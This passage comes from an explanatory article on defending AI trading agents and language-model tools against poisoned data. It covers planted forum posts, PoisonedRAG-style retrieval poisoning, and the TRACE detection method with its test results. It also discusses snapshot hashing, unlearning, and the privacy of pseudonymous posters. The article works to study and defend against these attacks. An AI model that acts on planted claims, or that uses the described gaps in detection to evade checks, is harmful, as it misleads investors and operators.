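After one minute, the results are the same whether the report is true or false. EDGAR may not help even after a day, because an arrest is not itself one of the events that Form 8-K lists. The company would have to report the chief executive's departure, but that might come weeks later or never. If the company were Apple, reporters would probably settle the question within an hour, but there might be no reporter who covers Larkmoor.

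Whether the agent should wait depends on how likely the report is to be true and what each mistake would cost. If *p* is the probability that the report is true, selling at once is better when:

p × loss from waiting > (1 − p) × loss from selling

Suppose waiting would cost $1,000 if the report is true, because the shares would fall another 10%. Selling on a false report and buying back later would cost $300. The agent should then sell at once only if *p*, the probability that the report is true, is above 300/1,300, or about 23%. A new account with a reliability of 5% is well below this threshold. A statement from Larkmoor itself would exceed it, unless the agent had reason to suspect that the account had been hijacked.

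Wang and Saxena suggest that the agent should need stronger evidence to make larger changes in a position. If a report is unconfirmed, the agent might sell only a tenth of its shares. That would reduce the cost of a false report to $30, but would save only $100 if the report were true.

Acting quickly is also less valuable when many agents do it together. In the simulated market, true bad news reduced the stock's value by 8%, and 400 agents without controls then pushed the price 9.6–11.1% below its new value. Their owners ended 4.2–5.9 percentage points behind investors who kept the stock. The simulation included traders who knew the stock's true value and bought when the price fell below it, so a real price might recover more slowly.

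### Records for a training corpus

Developers of training corpora can use slower checks, because months may pass before a model goes on sale. For example, they can save a dated snapshot of the data and publish its hashes. This works for the image datasets that Carlini and colleagues studied, because the maintainers had a copy from before any attack.

Hashes give less protection against planted comments. If the Larkmoor post is already in the thread when the developer takes the snapshot, the hash will only show that the false claim has not changed since. A snapshot is still useful after an attack, because an investigator can search the exact text the model was trained on.

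The developer should record each text's web address, crawl date and, where possible, author. If a regulator later exposes a group of paid writers, the developer can find their articles. Ordinary text extraction often discards the author's name along with the page layout, so the developer has to save the name deliberately.

A licensed feed can also notify the developer when a post is deleted from the forum. It would help to record who deleted it, since a moderator removing a post for spam is a warning sign, while a user deleting their own old post usually isn't. Deleting posts from a snapshot changes its hash, so the developer has to publish a new version and log the changes.

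Deletions also complicate historical sentiment data. If a provider removes spam from last year's scores, a client testing a strategy on those scores will see cleaner data than the live feed offered at the time. The provider could avoid this by keeping both versions.

The developer can also wait before adding new posts, so that moderators have time to act. If they remove a constant share *m* of the remaining planted posts each day, the share left after *d* days is:

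share left = (1 − m)ᵈ

If a forum removes 30% of its remaining planted posts each day, about 8% are left after a week. The 30% figure is invented, and real rates would vary between forums. A plausible lie that nobody reports could stay up indefinitely, especially if the promoter also moderates the forum.

Carlini and colleagues proposed a similar delay for Wikipedia snapshots, where it should work better because editors remove vandalism quickly. A week's delay hardly matters for a model that takes months to train, but it would make a live sentiment feed useless for trading on today's news.

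### Tracing an answer to its passages

After a tool gives a false answer, its operator needs to find the text responsible. The operator can start with the citations, but a model may use a passage without citing it. A more direct test is to remove one retrieved passage at a time and repeat the question. If the answer no longer mentions Larkmoor's contract once the forum post is removed, the post was probably responsible. This test can fail when two planted posts make the same claim, because either one may be enough to produce the answer.

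Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, a June paper, measure influence inside the model. Their tool, TRACE, calculates how strongly each token in a passage affects the probability that the model will write "Yes, the answer is:". For a token with embedding xᵢ, the influence is:

influence(xᵢ) = ‖∇ log P(y | x₁ … xₙ)‖

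Here *y* is the phrase "Yes, the answer is:", and x₁ … xₙ are the embeddings of the input tokens. ∇ gives the rate at which the log-probability changes with each component of xᵢ, and the bars combine these rates into a single magnitude.

TRACE looks for influential words that recur across several retrieved passages. It then replaces the set phrase with each of those words in turn, repeats the calculation, and raises an alarm if influential words recur again. These words often come from the attacker's chosen answer, so an operator can search the index for other passages that contain them.

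Chen and colleagues tested TRACE on six small open models and three general question sets, with five PoisonedRAG texts for each question. A sensitive setting detected over 90% of attacks in nearly all tests, and a strict setting kept the overall false-alarm rate below 10%, but no single setting did both. With a setting between the two, TRACE detected 88% of attacks on three of the models and raised false alarms on 13% of clean questions.

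The researchers also compared TRACE with RAGForensics, which uses a language model to find the texts behind an answer that someone already suspects. With Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions, TRACE detected 99% of attacks in 1.2 seconds per question, and RAGForensics detected 96% in 9 seconds. TRACE used its sensitive setting, and the comparison doesn't include false alarms, so its higher detection rate may partly reflect a greater tendency to raise them.

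Genuine agreement can also cause a false alarm. On 17 clean questions where at least three passages supported the correct answer, the false-alarm rate was 39%. Financial news would often produce such agreement, for example when several outlets report the same quarterly profit. At the middle setting, only about one alarm in 150 would be real if an attacker targeted one question in 1,000. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend TRACE as a first check before a more careful investigation.

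TRACE would probably not help much with the Larkmoor post. It looks for the same answer across several planted texts, and Chen and colleagues say they did not test it on attacks that use a single text. It also needs access to the model's internal calculations, which outsiders don't normally have for commercial chatbots.

### Removing what the tool has learned

Even after the operator deletes the post from the index, the claim may remain in a saved summary, another document that quotes the post, or a trading agent's memory. Wang and Saxena audited the code of seven published systems and found four that save memories or retrieved information to disk and reuse them without checking what was written. An agent could therefore keep trading on the false contract.

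Training on the post slightly changes many of the model's weights, and every later training step starts from those changed weights. The developer can't remove the post's effect just by reversing the original changes, because the later changes would also have been slightly different without the post.

The surest remedy is to remove the post from the corpus and retrain the model from scratch, which is extremely expensive for a large model. A developer could instead train separate models on different parts of the data and retrain only the affected one, but smaller models trained on less text may perform worse. Training the existing model further to deny the contract is cheaper, but the model might still repeat the claim if an investor words the question differently or if someone later fine-tunes it for another job.

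The developer also has to know which models were trained on the poisoned text. Other companies may have downloaded one of those models and built their own tools from it, and deleting the post from the original corpus doesn't change those copies.

### Checking accounts without exposing people

Many of these checks work better when an operator knows more about who posted, but forum users often have good reasons to hide their names. A Larkmoor employee might use a pseudonym to report that the company's meters fail in cold weather. Requiring a verified identity could silence that employee, while a real person paid by a promoter would pass the check.

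A forum can check that an account belongs to a human without publishing the person's name, and a pseudonymous account can still build a record. Privacy conflicts more with provenance when a provider such as Intercontinental Exchange anonymises user data before selling sentiment scores. The provider could check for new or coordinated accounts before removing the names, then publish the share of each score that came from accounts less than a month old. Clients would still have to trust the provider's checks.

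Replacing each username with a permanent random code would let clients run more checks themselves, such as whether the same accounts promote several small stocks. But a client could work out the usernames by matching the times of coded posts to public threads. Changing the codes every month would make this harder, but would also erase each account's record and hide slow campaigns.

Small companies are the hardest case because they need account checks most, but so few people discuss them that a critic is easier to identify. If only ten people discuss Larkmoor, the age of an account and the time of a post might be enough for the company to identify an employee who criticized it.
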